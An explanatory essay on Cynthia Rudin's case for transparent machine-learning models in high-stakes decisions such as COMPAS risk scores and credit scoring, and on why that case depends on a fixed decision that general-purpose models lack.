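# General-purpose AI models and the loss of a fixed decision to justify

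## The case for transparent models and the fixed decision it assumes

In machine learning, a computer fits a formula, called a model, to examples, so that no programmer has to write each rule by hand. Lenders use such models to estimate who will default, hospitals to estimate which patients may have a seizure, and American courts and parole boards to estimate who will commit another crime. These estimates can lead a lender to refuse someone a mortgage or a parole board to keep someone in prison for another year, so computer scientists, lawyers and regulators have long argued over whether people must be able to follow how a model arrives at them.

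*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) defines a *black box* as a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. A *transparent model*, also called inherently interpretable in the technical literature, is one whose own computation a person can follow. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards, often by fitting a second, simpler model to imitate the first.

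Most of the models in this debate do one job, whereas a *general-purpose model* does many. Article 3(63) of the European Union's AI Act defines it as a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its maker brings it to market, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. Recital 99 gives large generative models, which produce text, audio, images or video, as the typical example. The Act also distinguishes the model from the AI system around it, but doesn't draw a clear line between them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model is the trained parameters and their architecture, and that the system is the model plus an interface and any other components around it.

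### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. The paper argues that explaining a black box is the wrong remedy when its output has serious consequences.

Rudin first argues that an explanation simpler than the black box must differ from it for some inputs. If the explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, it would be the same function, and nobody would need the original. In her example, an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time. One explanation in ten is then wrong, and the person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

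Even perfect agreement on outputs would not show that two formulas use the same inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret risk score that American courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score using records from the county ProPublica had studied. The score seemed to fall with age along a bent line, which a linear model cannot capture. After they subtracted the age component, adding race to their models hardly improved the predictions. It reduced the best model's typical error on the raw score from 0.520 to 0.506. They argued that ProPublica's model had imitated COMPAS without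 revealing what COMPAS used. They could not confirm their own reconstruction, because only the owner of COMPAS has the formula.

Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" is stronger than her reasoning supports. A statement can leave out most of a computation and still be true of the part it covers. For example, "COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current charge is" is accurate by Rudin's own reading of the documentation, and it is useful to a judge. The reasoning does show that a simplified copy cannot replace the original model when someone needs to know how the original produced a particular output. A transparent model can meet that need even when it is long. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, any one of which is enough. A refused applicant needs to see only the ground that applied to her, such as a recent missed payment together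 with a high share of delinquent accounts, and that ground is what the model actually used to refuse her.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes predict better than transparent models, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or the number of late payments. On such data, she reports, elaborate methods such as neural networks often do no better than short lists of rules or simple weighted sums. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the model, find errors in the records and fix them brought much larger gains. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. A transparent model from Rudin's group did as well as the black boxes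 and won a prize.

She attributes these ties to noise in the outcome. When two people with identical records can go on to do different things, many different models fit the data about equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A larger set is more likely to contain a simple model. In the original paper, this was a conjecture with a sketch of an argument. In an August 2026 interview for AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she pointed to several mathematical results showing that noise lets simple models match complex ones under very general conditions. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report of a keynote she gave that spring, lists criminal justice, healthcare and lending among the noisy fields.

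Rudin grants that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision, where the raw data are pixels, and she proposes building vision networks whose reasoning people can inspect. She also allows that some high-stakes application might need a complete black box, though she has yet to encounter one.

Rudin bases her legal proposal on the two claims together. For certain high-stakes decisions, she proposes that nobody should deploy a black box when a transparent model performs equally well. A company that sold one anyway might be liable for something like false advertising. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. She later proposed the stronger rule to the US Senate, in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, for tabular data with uncertain outcomes. Part of her motive is that a firm selling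 a secret score profits from the secrecy, while a prisoner who stays in prison because of a mistake in the score bears the loss. But the rule has force only where somebody can compare the black box's performance with that of a transparent model.

### Predicting rearrest in Broward County

The comparison that made the argument famous uses COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), software owned by equivant, formerly Northpointe. Staff fill in a 137-item questionnaire about a defendant. A formula combines some of the items into a raw score, which the software converts into a number from 1 to 10 based on the local population. Rudin and colleagues quote the published form of the score for violent reoffending. It subtracts weighted terms for current age and age at first arrest, then adds weighted terms for history of violence, vocational and educational problems,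 and history of noncompliance. COMPAS is a black box more because equivant keeps the weights secret than because the model is complex, and Rudin thinks it would count as a transparent model if equivant published it.

ProPublica supplied the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), its journalists selected people in Broward County, Florida, who had been arrested in 2013 or 2014 and assessed by the county with COMPAS, and collected records of their later arrests through March 2016.

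Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used these records to test CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. "Best" has an exact meaning here. CORELS minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.005, a further rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm computes, for each partial list, a lower limit on the score that any completion of it could reach, and discards the partial list if that limit is already worse than the best complete list so far. When nothing remains to examine, the surviving list is provably optimal for the training data. One of the lists it found, the one Rudin reprints, reads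 as follows:

1. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and male, predict rearrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The first three lines are the rules and the fourth is the default. To compare such lists with COMPAS, Angelino and colleagues split the 6,907 complete records into ten parts, and repeatedly trained on nine and tested on the tenth. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. On average, CORELS was right in 66.5% of test cases and COMPAS in 66.0%, a gap much smaller than the variation between test parts. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, did not do statistically significantly better.

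Both figures are modest. About 46% of the people in the data did reoffend, so predicting "no" for everybody would have been right about 54% of the time. COMPAS and the rule list are tied, but both are weak predictors, as one would expect from the argument from noise. Like COMPAS, the rule list wrongly flags black defendants more often than white ones, which is the pattern that had drawn ProPublica's attention. With the list, at least, a reader can see where the pattern may come from. The list uses age and prior offences, and black defendants in the Broward data were on average younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4, compared with 2.6 for white defendants). Because the rules are visible, people can argue about whether a court should use those inputs.

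In her summary, Rudin compares the list's three inputs (age, prior offences and sex) with the "130+ factors" of COMPAS and concludes that typing errors are more likely with more inputs. If a clerk gets each item wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among *n* items is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 73% for 130 items and 3% for three.

The 73% needs a correction, however, because errors affect the score only if they are in items that feed into it. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study that had made the same comparison, states that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, conceded that the violence score uses at most 26 of the items. The two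 counts may well be compatible, since one input can summarise a dozen answers.

| Items entered by hand | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 3 (the CORELS list) | 3% |
| 6 (equivant's count of COMPAS inputs) | 6% |
| 26 (items behind the violence score) | 23% |
| 130 (nearly the whole questionnaire) | 73% |

On the count of 26, COMPAS is still roughly eight times as exposed to a data-entry error as the rule list. But the stronger argument for the rule list is that a prisoner can check whether an error changed the prediction. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in the United States, was denied parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only later and could not get the decision changed, because he could see his inputs but needed the formula to show that the mistake had affected his score. If the board had used the CORELS list, and a clerk had recorded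 four prior offences for a thirty-year-old who had three, the prisoner could have worked through the rules by hand, found that the true figure took him from line 3 to line 4, and shown the board that the error had reversed the prediction. If the clerk had written six instead of five, he could have found in the same way that the error did not change the prediction.

Errors can still occur when a formula is public. Rudin and colleagues describe a Californian case in which someone mistyped a criminal-history entry in a simple scoring system. The court released the defendant before trial, and the defendant killed a bystander. In their 2020 reply, they wrote that they were not recommending that courts adopt the three rules, only pointing out that people can criticise a model they can read.

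### What the argument takes as given

The Broward case is an example of a *fixed decision*, a named prediction or choice whose inputs, outcome, decision-maker and affected person are identifiable before anyone builds the model. Rudin's argument uses each of these elements, along with the dataset and the known consequences of error that come with them.

The outcome is defined as a new charge within two years of the assessment. Without a defined outcome, neither "accuracy" nor "equally accurate" has a meaning. The inputs are named and few enough to print on a form, so a prisoner can check them for errors. Both the inputs and the outcome appear in one dataset, so two models can be tested on the same cases. That dataset is weaker evidence than the precise figures above suggest, because they all come from one county over about two years, and the cross-validation tested CORELS on the same population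 it was trained on. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) observe in *It's COMPASlicated* that papers on algorithmic fairness commonly use the ProPublica data because earlier papers did, which is little evidence of how well the data represent criminal justice. Still, records from another county would settle doubts about the Broward result.

The case for transparency depends on the people involved as much as on the data. A judge or parole board has to combine the score with facts the model did not include, such as a new drug-treatment programme or the gravity of the present charge. Rudin objects that nobody can do this sensibly without knowing how much weight the score already gives to age or past offences. There is also an identifiable person who is affected by the score and has a reason to check it. Northpointe told Rudin and her co-authors that every agency using its instruments has full access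 to the variables and the scoring logic. They replied that the agency is not the person being scored. In Wisconsin, the only information about the method in that person's presentence report is that it is proprietary.

Finally, people can say what harm a mistake does. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* contrasts handwriting recognition and online advertising, where an error matters little, with decisions in which one false positive may be too many. In slides from 2021, Rudin listed errors doing little harm among the things that anyone using a black box takes for granted. People can identify the harm without putting a number on it. CORELS counts a needless detention and a dangerous release as equal errors, and Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are unfit for making policy partly because they leave out the harm each error does. But both kinds of error are known, and a legislature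 could decide how to weigh them.

The definition of transparency also depends on someone settling what a model is for before deciding what it would mean to understand it. Rudin calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and holds that no all-purpose definition of it can exist. In practice, a transparent model is one whose builders have used knowledge of the field to restrict its form. For rearrest the restriction is brevity, because people can hold only a handful of conditions in mind at once. For some other tables it may be monotonicity, which means that raising one input while the others stay fixed never moves the output in the wrong direction. Brevity is useless for photographs of birds, since no small set of pixels means anything, so Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of known species, much as experts do when they explain an identification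 to one another.

The developer of a general-purpose model trains it before most of its uses exist. One company may build it into a tool for drafting letters and another into one that sorts job applications, though nobody might have thought of either use when training began. Sun and colleagues write that today's large language models are "not obviously models of anything in the traditional sense", and Rudin told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability means for them. Rudin's case for transparent models is strong when somebody has already fixed the decision. It is unclear how much of that case still holds when the developer cannot name an outcome, list the inputs, test on an agreed dataset, or say who will decide, who will bear the result, or how much harm a mistake will do.

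## Which parts of the case fail when a model has no fixed use

Domain constraints are the part of Rudin's argument that depends most on a fixed decision, because nobody can say what shape a formula should have before knowing what it is for. Monotonicity is the clearest example, since it has an exact definition.

### Monotonicity in a credit score

A monotonicity constraint requires a model *f* with a numerical output to be either increasing or decreasing in an input *k*. Let *x* and *x*′ be lists of inputs that are identical except that *x*′ has a larger value of input *k*. For every such pair, *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) if the model is increasing in *k*, and *f*(*x*′) ≤ *f*(*x*) if it is decreasing.

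In the following invented credit score, a lender adds up the points for three inputs and approves anyone with 50 or more.

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | none: 40; one: 30; two: 20; three or more: 5 |
| Share of credit limit in use | under 30%: 30; 30–70%: 20; over 70%: 5 |
| Age of oldest account | under 2 years: 5; 2–10 years: 15; over 10 years: 20 |

An applicant with three missed payments, half of her credit limit in use and a five-year-old account scores 5 + 20 + 15 = 40, and the lender refuses her. With two missed payments she would have scored 55 and got the loan. The score decreases as missed payments increase because the points in the first row only fall.

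Without the constraint, a learning algorithm might not produce such a row. The training data may contain only a few people with three missed payments, and several of them may have repaid. The algorithm could then give that group 25 points, and a borrower with two missed payments would gain by missing a third. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes the constraint as generally protective in credit scoring, since it stops a score from penalising a borrower who reduces what she owes. The paper also warns that monotonicity does not guarantee fairness. A monotone score can still make more mistakes about one group than about another.

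How a builder enforces the constraint depends on the type of model. The score above is additive, meaning that it sums a separate term for each input. An additive model is monotone in an input exactly when that input's term is, so seven comparisons between neighbouring entries in the table are enough to check all 36 combinations of answers. A lattice network is not additive. It stores a value at every point of a grid and interpolates between them, so a lattice with one value for each of the 36 combinations would have to keep 75 neighbouring pairs in the right order during training. An ordinary neural network is monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease. Popular software for boosted decision trees offers monotonicity as a setting (*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, 2025).

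The builder needs to know what the model predicts to choose which direction to impose, because none of these methods provides it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) makes this dependence part of its rule for individuals: if two people differ only in a feature with a known positive relationship to the target, the one with more of it should not get the worse judgement. The constraint is therefore specific to an input and a target, and a general-purpose model has no single target.

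### When the use reverses the sign

Write the model as *f*(*x*, *u*), where *u* is the use. In practice *u* is often an instruction that the deployer, the organisation putting the model to work, places around the input. Let *s*(*u*) be +1 if more missed payments should raise the output in use *u*, and −1 if they should lower it. When *x*′ contains more missed payments than *x* and is otherwise the same, the right constraint is

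*s*(*u*) × [*f*(*x*′, *u*) − *f*(*x*, *u*)] ≥ 0.

Suppose someone writes "I have missed three payments" to two organisations that use the same model. A lender asks the model for a credit score, and the sentence should lower the score, so *s* is −1. A debt charity asks the model how urgently an adviser should call back, and the sentence should raise the priority, so *s* is +1.

A developer who builds the lender's direction into the whole model spoils the charity's queue, because a caller with three missed payments can never rank above an otherwise identical caller with two. Building in the charity's direction spoils the credit score. If the developer imposes both directions on every use, the two inequalities together force *f*(*x*′, *u*) = *f*(*x*, *u*), so missed payments cannot affect the output. The remaining option is to let the direction vary with the use, but that requires a value of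 *s* for each use, and nobody has a list of the uses when training begins.

Text causes two more problems. First, the definition holds all other inputs fixed, but a sentence is not divided into separate inputs. A writer who adds that the payments failed because the bank froze her account by mistake has changed what the missed payments mean. Second, many outputs have no order. If a third organisation asks the model to translate the sentence into Polish, no translation is higher or lower than another.

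If the lender and the charity both care about financial distress, a developer could make the model's internal estimate of distress increase with missed payments, then constrain the lender's score to fall as distress rises and the charity's priority to rise with it. That would work for these two uses, but it would not help a solicitor preparing a complaint that a lender recorded payments wrongly. For her, three disputed entries are evidence about the lender and may not be evidence of her client's distress at all.

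### Monotone layers inside a language model

Recent work comes close to this idea of constraining an internal quantity. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, changed part of a transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word's internal representation separately. That representation is a list of numbers, *h*. Cooper and colleagues choose a few directions in it that stand for meanings, for instance by training a simple detector on pairs of prompts in which one is a stronger version of the other. A matrix *A* reads off the position of *h* along these directions. Each feed-forward layer then computes

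*F*(*h*) = *h* + *A*⁺*g*(*Ah*),

where *g* is a small network without negative weights and *A*⁺ converts its result back into the original form. If one representation is at least as high as another in every chosen direction before this step, it still is afterwards. The attention layers stay unconstrained, because they have to deal with words such as "not" and "except".

The experiments used T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarise news articles. An attack that replaced up to five pieces of text per article, choosing the most damaging replacements, succeeded in 63% of cases against an ordinary fine-tuned version and in 19% against the monotone one. The monotone version scored slightly lower on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, at 24.2 compared with 25.0. A second kind of attack hardly affected any of the models, so it could not be used to compare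 their robustness. Cooper and colleagues also write of robustness to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but their experiments measured only damage to summaries.

This is good evidence that monotone parts can fit inside a small language model with little loss of performance, but it does not give the borrower what the points table gives her. Cooper and colleagues state that their definition does not make the whole transformer monotone, and an attention layer can reverse an order that the feed-forward layers have preserved. Someone also has to choose the directions before training, which again requires knowing what will matter.

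A related proposal concerns training data. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) studies how the probabilities a model assigns to answers move when the human preferences it learns from change. The paper proves that an algorithm with the strongest form of monotonicity exists, but describes the property as very demanding and unlikely to hold in practice when developers fine-tune language models. Even if it held, the property would have no bearing on missed payments.

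A model can still be tested for a named use. The lender can write pairs of applications that differ only in the number of missed payments and check that the score never rises as that number increases. A single failure proves a fault, but a pass is weaker evidence than the seven comparisons in the points table, because those cover every possible applicant and no set of pairs covers all the ways of describing one's finances. A check by the applicant has the same weakness. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proposes using LIME, a method that fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one case, and looking for inputs that push in the wrong direction. LIME is a post-hoc explanation, so its formula may be wrong about the model. Passing the lender's tests also provides no evidence about how the model behaves when the charity uses it.

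### Few inputs and separate contributions

Sparsity limits how many inputs a model may use. Three inputs may be enough to predict rearrest, and a few different ones may be enough to predict loan default, but a model that predicts both needs all of them. If a model's uses are unforeseen, nobody can say which inputs are safe to leave out.

Additivity fails on text even when a model has only one use. The word "never" helps an applicant who writes "I have never missed a payment" and hurts one who writes "I have never paid on time". The word's effect depends on the words around it, so no fixed contribution is right for both sentences.

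Some evidence from vision models counts against the idea that a general-purpose model will use concepts people recognise even if nobody can impose a form on it in advance. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared broadly trained models with models of the same size trained on labelled images. People understood the general models less well in two kinds of test, in which they either pointed at part of an image or described in writing what a feature responded to. The paper suggests that generality itself may lead a model to learn features that people cannot make sense of. This is tentative because the paper tested only six models, and one of the most capable, DINOv3, was also among the easiest of the general models to understand.

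### Comparing accuracy without a shared task

Rudin's second claim was that transparent models predict as well as black boxes on many high-stakes tasks. It rests on the Rashomon set, which Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define as

*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }.

*F* is the class of models being considered, *L*(*f*) is the share of cases in a dataset that model *f* gets wrong, *f*\* is the model in *F* that makes the fewest mistakes, and θ is the margin that counts as "about as good". With θ at 0.01, the set contains every model whose error rate is within one percentage point of the best model's.

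Some arithmetic shows how noise enlarges the set. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and a simpler one in 10%, and chance then flips the outcome for a share ρ of people, independently of anything in their records. An error rate of *L* becomes *L*(1 − 2ρ) + ρ. With ρ at 0.3, the two error rates become 32% and 34%. The models are now harder to tell apart, because the gap between them has shrunk from five points to two, while the standard error of the complex model's error rate, measured on 1,000 people, has risen from 0.7 to 1.5 points.

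Semenova and colleagues prove that noise raises the variance of the error. Higher variance makes results on the training data a worse guide to results on new data. The analyst notices this during validation and switches to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. The researchers confirmed this last step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. The argument also depends on simple models being able to perform nearly as well as complex ones.

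The credit data from FICO's competition fit the theory well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in the paper behind the keynote that INFORMS reported, list seven methods with accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, differences not much larger than the variation between test samples. A transparent additive model has the highest accuracy, and a single decision tree with seven end points reaches about 72%. A large set of good models also makes domain constraints easy to meet. For some types of model, software can now list every good one, and a user can keep those that are monotone.

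The case relies on one dataset, one class of models and one measure of error. A language model has a training loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and many models may come close to the lowest possible value. But two models that predict text equally well may differ in how well they judge loan applications. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) listed the connection between low training loss and low error on a later task as an open theoretical problem. Their Stanford report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, covers what lawyers now call general-purpose models.

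One could measure the error separately for each use instead. A good general-purpose model would then have to belong to the Rashomon set of every use, and adding a use can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it. Each set may contain a simple model even if the overlap contains none. Averaging the errors does not solve the problem, because "equally accurate" has no meaning until someone decides how much weight each use gets. Suppose model A is wrong in 20% of the lender's cases and 40% of the charity's, and model B in 30% and 25%. With equal weights, B has the lower average error, at 27.5% to A's 30%. If the lender's cases count for four-fifths of the average, A has the lower error, at 24% to B's 29%.

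Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits her argument from noise to problems in which the input does not fully determine the answer. Two people with identical records may behave differently, for example, whereas a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She places computer vision and language among the problems without noise and says that very complex neural networks dominate both.

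That classification is too simple for language. Many different words can follow "I have missed three", so the next word is about as uncertain as a rearrest, yet complex models predict it far better than simple ones. The amount of data probably explains part of this. Semenova and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between training error and true error, and its noise term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The Broward study had 6,907 complete records, whereas developers train language models on trillions of words. The theorem covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't directly apply to text, but it suggests that noise favours simple models mainly when data are scarce. The other condition also fails, since no known short formula predicts text nearly as well as a large language model.

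A developer also cannot expect to train a large model first and then find a simple equivalent. The Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, can be extremely small when a complicated function produces the labels without any noise. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that this is the case when imitating a finished model, so a simpler imitation will probably be less accurate. They hold that transparent models should be the default, but they allow exceptions, including cases where there is no practical way to build one.

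A general-purpose model can be compared with a transparent model when someone uses it for a fixed decision. A lender that asks a language model to predict default has a defined outcome and a noisy dataset, and can test the language model against a points table. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes where an equally accurate transparent model exists could apply to that use. It could not apply to a developer's release of the model for any purpose, because there is no fixed decision on which to compare the two.

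### Fairness without a known population

Rudin's case also assumed an identifiable person who is affected by the result and has a reason to check it. When a model has no fixed use, that person is missing. This is also a problem for fairness researchers, because their measures rely on the same elements as a fixed decision. One common measure, equalised odds, requires a model to have the same rates of false alarms and correct alarms in every group. To calculate it, an auditor needs an outcome, a list of groups and a population to count.

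Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that nobody can supply these for a general-purpose language model. A court that uses a risk score has a local population, but a language model is trained on text rather than a table of people, so it has no identifiable population for which it could be fair. They also cite a proof that no model of any practical interest can be fair for every population it might be used on.

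Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want gender kept out of its decisions, but someone writing an email about a situation where gender matters needs the model to consider it, and a doctor may need to know a patient's sex and whether she is pregnant. A developer who removes this information for the lender harms the other two. It is also difficult to delete such information without losing other information. In one of the paper's examples, a woman finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If the word "Portugal" is removed, the reader can no longer infer that she probably went to Brazil.

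Anthis and colleagues add that fairness "does not compose", meaning that two components that are each fair can form an unfair system. This matters for general-purpose models because companies use them as components. A developer's assurance about the model would not carry over to a product that combines it with a search engine or a second model.

The paper's title overstates its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the difficulties. Part of their case is that current training methods cannot change how a model treats gender in lending without also changing how it treats gender elsewhere, and better methods could remove that obstacle. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which restores a named use and a known group of people.

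Whether a characteristic should matter can depend on the situation. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treated any difference in how groups are treated as a fault. American law sometimes requires treating groups differently. For example, a shop that bans headwear may forbid an employee's baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each, and the right answer distinguishes between groups in only half of the questions. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising differences that matter.

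Models may be better at this than their scores suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they often fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. When the researchers made models identify the relevant differences before deciding, results improved across ten models and four sets of tests. By the same reasoning, a capable model may well lower the lender's score and raise the charity's priority without any constraint, because it can work out from the instruction what each organisation wants. But people can find out whether the model has learned the right direction only by checking each use, whereas with the points table the lender knows the direction before the first applicant arrives.

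### One model or many

A check on one use of a model reveals more about another use when the two share more of the model's internal mechanisms. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues called this the "one model–many models" nature of such systems. Their main example was GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. At one extreme, a model relies on a limited number of general mechanisms, such as one for comparing quantities, and understanding them is enough to understand its behaviour on every task. At the other, it is a collection of separate experts, and an explanation of how it does arithmetic reveals nothing about how it translates French. Bommasani and colleagues did not know where GPT-3 lay between these extremes.

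What seems to be one task could turn out to be several. GPT-3's accuracy at judging whether a film review was favourable changed when the prompt was reworded, such as from "Her sentiment towards the film was" to "My overall feeling was that the movie was". If the lender's score and the charity's priority both depend on one internal estimate of distress, a fault the lender finds is a warning to the charity. Otherwise, each organisation has to investigate for itself. Bommasani and colleagues also observed that the wide adoption of these models was "at odds" with pleas like Rudin's for transparent models in high-stakes decisions.

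Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations still applies when a model has no fixed decision to justify. A simplified copy of a model differs from the original somewhere, whatever the original is for, and a model with more uses has more places where the copy can go wrong. Her remedy, building a transparent model in the first place, does need a fixed decision, because she defines transparency by the domain and a general-purpose model has no particular domain. In August 2026 she told AIhub that nobody yet knows what interpretability means for large language models, and she called the question an important direction for future work.

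In the same interview she accepted black boxes either where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output afterwards, as when a model outlines an organ on a medical scan. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on either exception, because the same model may write an advertisement for one customer and assess a borrower for another, with nobody checking the result.

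## The view that each high-stakes use should get its own transparent model

A lender, a court or an emergency department can name the decisions it makes, even though the developer of a general-purpose model cannot name the decisions the model will affect. Lending is still a fixed decision, whatever software the lender buys. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, was the industry's standard method by the 1990s, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. Bail is also still a fixed decision, and *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a randomised trial in Utah of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that judges see when they decide whether to release someone before trial.

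On this view, the case for transparent models still holds when general-purpose models are available, but the responsibility for acting on it shifts to the deployer, which must do so when it adopts a high-stakes use.

### Rudin's rule and its exceptions

Rudin presented her version of this view to the US Senate on 29 November 2023, at a forum on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the organisers had combined the four topics because they were intertwined (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). The session was closed, but Schumer released the participants' position papers, according to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023).

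In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin applied her ban on black boxes to decisions that deeply affect someone's life, where the data are tabular and the outcomes uncertain. At a minimum, she wanted it to cover bail and parole, home loans, and many healthcare decisions. She allowed exceptions where the model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result. The first exception never applies to the predictions the ban covers, because their outcomes are uncertain, so only the second matters in practice.

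She also warned the Senate about models that people "recycle", designing them for one purpose and using them for another, where they may perform worse. Her examples were bail, parole and social services. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, because its developer designed it for almost none of its uses. Under Rudin's rule, a bank that wants to use one to predict default would have to compare it with transparent models on the bank's own loans, however well it had performed elsewhere.

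In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested seven transparent methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that the methods' ranking varied across datasets. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it. A deployer that finds one transparent method less accurate than an opaque model therefore has not ruled out that another transparent method could match it.

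### Accuracy when a language model decides alone

Language models have mostly predicted poorly on loan records. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested several on loan applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States, and none beat logistic regression. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model predicting loan status had an AUC of 50.5%, compared with 64.3% for boosted decision trees. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Boosted trees are also a black box, so this second result shows only that the language model missed a signal in the data.

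Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, ran a more direct test on the home-equity loan data from FICO's competition. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, judged each applicant directly, it was right 50.7% of the time. It labelled about four-fifths of applicants as at risk in a sample where only half were. The researchers then had the same model propose ten yes-or-no features and fill them in for each applicant, and used a logistic regression to make the prediction from them. After each round they showed the model which cases the regression had got wrong and let it replace weak features. The regression was right 69.0% of the time. Each test used only 100 applicants, but the gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

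Language models do better in medicine, especially with text. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of them with 11 conventional models and five older language models that need training for each task. In predicting hospital deaths from notes written in the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUC of 90.8% without any training on the task, compared with 88.0% for the best older language model. On tables of measurements, a specialised neural network trained on the full dataset reached 94.3%. GPT-4o reached 86.0%, compared with 80.0% for the same network when it had very little training data.

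Rudin's claim about accuracy is hardest to defend when data is scarce. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 data on 10 to 50 past patients in the prompt and asked about new ones. On average, the two models beat logistic regression and the other conventional methods when there were fewer than 50 past patients. The researchers chose three datasets published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The advantage depended on telling the models what the columns meant, which suggests that they were using medical knowledge from their training. A hospital facing a rare disease may therefore be unable to build an equally accurate transparent model from its own records alone.

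Most of these experiments used models that are no longer the strongest. *VRLLM* (2026) tested successive generations of models on 10,000 transactions and found steady improvement. GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessors, but all the models remained far below the level the paper considers necessary for production. Rudin's rule may still hold if language models improve further. If noise limits every model's accuracy, as she argues, a better language model may only match a good points table, and her rule is to choose the table when the two are equally accurate.

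### What a person can check

A radiologist can check a model's outline of an organ on a medical scan, the example Rudin gave AIhub, by comparing it with the organ visible on the scan. A judge can't check a prediction that someone will be rearrested within two years in the same way, because those years haven't passed yet. She can make her own prediction, but that wouldn't show whether the model's was correct.

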